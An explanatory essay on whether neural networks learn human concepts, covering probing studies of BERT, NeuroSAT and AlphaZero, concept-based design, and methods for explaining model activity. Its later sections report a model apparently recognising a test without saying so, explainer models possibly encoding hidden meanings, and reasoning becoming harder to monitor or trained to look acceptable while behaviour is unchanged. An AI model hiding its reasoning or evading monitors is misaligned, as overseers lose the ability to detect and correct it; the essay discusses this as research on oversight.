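Older language software often processed text in a fixed sequence of steps. It labelled each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on), worked out the grammar, identified names, determined who did what to whom, and finally decided which expressions referred to the same thing. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned to fill in missing words and had no such steps built in. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained small classifiers to do each of these tasks from BERT's internal activity. They added BERT's 24 layers to the classifiers' input one at a time and measured how much each layer helped. On average, the information needed for each task became available in roughly the traditional order, with parts of speech first and shared references last.

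Individual sentences did not always follow that order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled "Toronto" as a place. In later layers, they identified it as the thing someone had "smoked", or beaten, and changed the label to an organisation, the sports team. A strict pipeline would have passed the early mistake to the later steps. BERT's training seems to have reproduced the linguists' categories but not the rule that each step must finish before the next begins.

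The appearance of grammar in BERT is less surprising than that of king safety in AlphaZero, because BERT learned from human writing. NeuroSAT is closer to AlphaZero in this respect. Its task is to decide whether a logical formula has a solution, meaning a way of setting its variables to true or false that satisfies every clause. It learned from millions of random formulas, each labeled only as solvable or unsolvable.

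In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found several ideas in NeuroSAT that people had used in handwritten solvers. One is support. A variable supports a clause when it alone satisfies the clause, so changing the variable would break it. For example, if *x*, *y* and *z* are all true, *x* supports the clause "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is false". A variable that supports many clauses is probably set correctly.

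NeuroSAT represents each variable and its negation with 128 numbers each, but about 98% of the variation in those numbers lies along two directions. Position along the first direction indicates both whether a variable is currently true and roughly how many clauses it supports. The network's first guess sets each variable to whichever value appears more often in the formula, which is the same starting point that many handwritten solvers use.

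NeuroSAT represented support less accurately when it failed. On difficult formulas that it solved, 81% of the variables that supported no clauses had values in the expected range. The share was 60% when it failed but ended close to a solution, and 46% when it ended far from one. The poor representation may have caused the failures, or harder formulas may have caused both.

Shoham and colleagues had better evidence that NeuroSAT's internal variables were useful. They trained a simpler network, with 91% fewer parameters, to reproduce a compressed version of NeuroSAT's activity, and it solved formulas as well as NeuroSAT did. They could not train the same simple network on the original task. They also changed a rule in WalkSAT, a handwritten solver, to follow one of the concepts, and it found solutions about 1.5 times as fast.

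### A concept that the network doesn't use

Decoding a concept from a network does not show that the network uses it. For example, probes of AlphaZero's early layers could read Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which scores how well a side's combination of pieces works together. But probes could not read it from the last layer before the network chooses moves and evaluates positions, and the term had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. Someone who saw only the early result might have concluded that AlphaZero judges positions partly by imbalance.

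*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must alter the concept's role in the prediction. Linear probes test only the first condition. Tenney and colleagues likewise warn that finding a linguistic pattern in BERT does not show how BERT uses it.

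Freiesleben applies both conditions to a well-known study that matched individual units in image networks with concepts people had marked in photographs. The study counted a unit as a match if its active region and the marked region overlapped by at least 4%, where 100% means identical regions. The best examples shown overlapped by only about 30%. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units usually had only a small effect on the network's ability to recognise the affected category, though in one extreme case performance fell by half.

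These results count only against storing each concept in a single unit. A network can still represent a human concept by spreading it over many units, and a linear probe can find it there. But concept bottleneck models usually give each concept one unit. Freiesleben cites experiments in which forcing units to respond to one category reduced accuracy, while discouraging this selectivity sometimes improved it. The experiments used categories such as animals rather than attributes such as stripes, so they are only indirect evidence that giving each concept one unit reduces accuracy.

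Networks also use patterns that people ignore. A particular texture can be a reliable sign of a sweater, although people usually recognise a sweater by its shape. A change too small for a person to see can make a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and guesses that useful non-human concepts outnumber useful human ones.

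*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) gives a reason why image classifiers may not learn human concepts. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate with each other and because the same concepts help with many tasks. An image classifier doesn't have to communicate, and it may find a shortcut that works for its one task. This argument is much weaker for language models, which learn from what people write to each other and have to handle a huge range of tasks.

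### Concepts that chess players lacked

Starting from a list of human concepts can also hide what else a network has learned. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns that an automatic method found in AlphaZero's later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that appear in AlphaZero's games but not in those of human grandmasters.

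The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The researchers then looked for directions in this activity that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from worse ones it had considered. To test whether a direction was useful, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on other positions of the same kind. They discarded directions that could be explained equally well by the activity from the human games.

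Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied some of the remaining concepts. They tried to solve a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, a strong player would normally keep attacking the king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
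|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, where a correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose. They may have improved partly because they learned to look for strange moves in general, and no comparison group studied ordinary positions. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

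If the result holds up, it supports Sutton's claim that people cannot write down all the right abstractions in advance. Stockfish's terms came from centuries of chess study and still left something out. The result would also suggest that some concepts are missing only because nobody has learned them yet. Developers could add such concepts to a concept layer after training reveals them, and Steerling-8B's unknown concepts already leave room for them. Naming them would be difficult, though. Schut and colleagues note that any description in ordinary language will make a new idea sound like a familiar one.

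### Human knowledge that enters through data

Anna Rogers argues in her essay for ICLR Blogposts that the bitter lesson has a loophole. Sutton wrote about the knowledge researchers build into their systems, but not the knowledge in their training data. In Rogers's view, scaling has made language models more dependent on human knowledge because larger models need more text. Developers also choose their data to improve results on particular tests. She compares this with the old practice of writing hundreds of rules, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern.

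Rogers cites Sutton's remark on Patel's podcast, on 26 September 2025, that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Sutton went on to ask whether they would lose out to systems that can get more data from experience. Rogers doubts that this can happen wherever human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn. A program can't make up facts about the world or about how people speak, and text written by another model doesn't solve the problem, because that model also learned from people.

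Rogers's argument is strongest for subjects such as law, manners or local history, where only people can supply the facts. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can learn from its own attempts, much as AlphaZero did. In either case, a model can learn human concepts from its data without being given a fixed list of them, as CLIP did.

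People can also use their own concepts to guide training without building a layer for them. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025, starts from experiments in which people looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. Their choices reveal which things they regard as similar. For example, someone shown two dogs and a lorry will pick the lorry, and someone shown two spaniels and a greyhound will pick the greyhound. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate these choices, then adjusted several existing vision models so that the similarities between their internal representations of pictures came closer to the teacher's.

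The adjusted models matched people's judgements better on both broad and fine distinctions. They also did better on other tasks, including recognising kinds of images unlike those in their training data. Human knowledge improved performance here, as the attribute labels did for the bird classifier that could ignore its attributes when naming the species. Nobody had to list the concepts behind the judgements, and the network could still represent anything else it needed. But making a network's similarity judgements more human-like doesn't give it variables that a person can read or correct. The result also doesn't show whether the benefit would last as the models and their training data grow.

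Goodfire proposes guiding training with concepts that researchers find in the model itself, an approach it calls intentional design. For example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate will learn some mathematics and also start to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split each training update into its effects on different named features, so that a developer can keep the changes to mathematics and reject the changes to pirate speech.

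Removing the pirate part of each update fails because the model learns the same behaviour another way. A concept layer has a similar problem when training moves useful information around it. Goodfire says it has methods that the model did not get around in its experiments, including one for reducing false statements. The company sells interpretability tools and describes this work as an early step. Its claim to be on the right side of the bitter lesson also depends on whether the methods improve with more computation, which a few successful demonstrations can't show. But a person's choice would affect only what the model learns from each example, and the model's internal variables would still arise from training.

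### Training a model to explain another model

Researchers can also leave a model unchanged and train a second model to explain it. The second model might predict how the first will behave, or what will happen if someone alters part of the first model's internal activity. If the second model can answer only from a short list of learned concepts, people can inspect that list. The explainer should improve with more data and computation, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts it will find.

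*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method that uses ordinary text instead of a list.

1. One language model receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a description of it.
2. Another language model receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
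3. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The description is a bottleneck because it is the only information the second model receives about the numbers. It can use any words, unlike a fixed list of 112 bird attributes. The method works on recorded activity, so it doesn't reduce the performance of the model under study.

Anthropic used these descriptions when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test although its written output did not mention this. The researchers checked such findings with other methods. They also found that descriptions became more informative as training went on.

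However, training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the descriptions are accurate. The two models could come to use a phrase as a code for something it doesn't normally mean without making the reconstruction worse, which would be a form of leakage. A fluent sentence may also be more convincing than a score labelled "hooked beak", even when the sentence is wrong.

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into methods of this kind. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved more manageable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic bases some of its product monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable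 enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

These tools avoid the bitter lesson's objection to human-specified structure, because people specify only the task and the language of the answer. But they don't provide the direct control that a strict concept layer does. Editing a description of a model's activity doesn't change the model's answer unless someone translates the edit back into the model's internal numbers.

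### Written reasoning

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text works somewhat like a concept layer, since people can read it and the final answer can depend on it, but nobody chose a list of concepts for it. The model learned to write from human text, and further training rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers. This readable layer became common because writing out the steps improves performance on hard problems.

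Part of the reason is that a transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results into its reasoning and read them back. For easier problems, it can work out the answer internally and write reasoning that leaves out what determined the answer.

Sutton does not expect AI systems to keep reasoning in human language. In a 2025 essay, he and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, argued that more efficient ways of thinking surely exist and may use non-human languages. They expected systems that learn from their own experience to discover them. They also thought that systems that imitate human thought could inherit human errors, as they would have if they had learned physics from people who explained nature through spirits. This extends the bitter lesson from a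 model's concepts to the language in which it reasons.

In the same year, Tomek Korbak and a large group of AI researchers argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable while it still is. They acknowledged that this reasoning is an incomplete record, but pointed out that it had already helped people notice when a model intended to misbehave. They warned that training could destroy this advantage, for instance if developers trained models designed to reason in unlabeled numbers instead of words. They wanted developers to measure how readable a model's reasoning is and consider the result when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it.

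The two positions are compatible, because Silver and Sutton predicted what training would favour, while Korbak and his co-authors recommended that developers sometimes resist it. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that models' reasoning is already becoming less readable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

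This decline can happen while a model still writes in ordinary language. As the model becomes more capable, it can do more of the work before it writes anything, so the text carries less of what determines the answer. Critics of concept layers predict a similar decline for concepts that people choose. But written reasoning can use any word in the language, so its decline can't be caused by a concept missing from a fixed list.

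Developers could try to reverse the decline by rewarding reasoning that looks clear and harmless. Korbak and his co-authors warned against doing this carelessly, because a model can learn to produce acceptable text without changing what it does.
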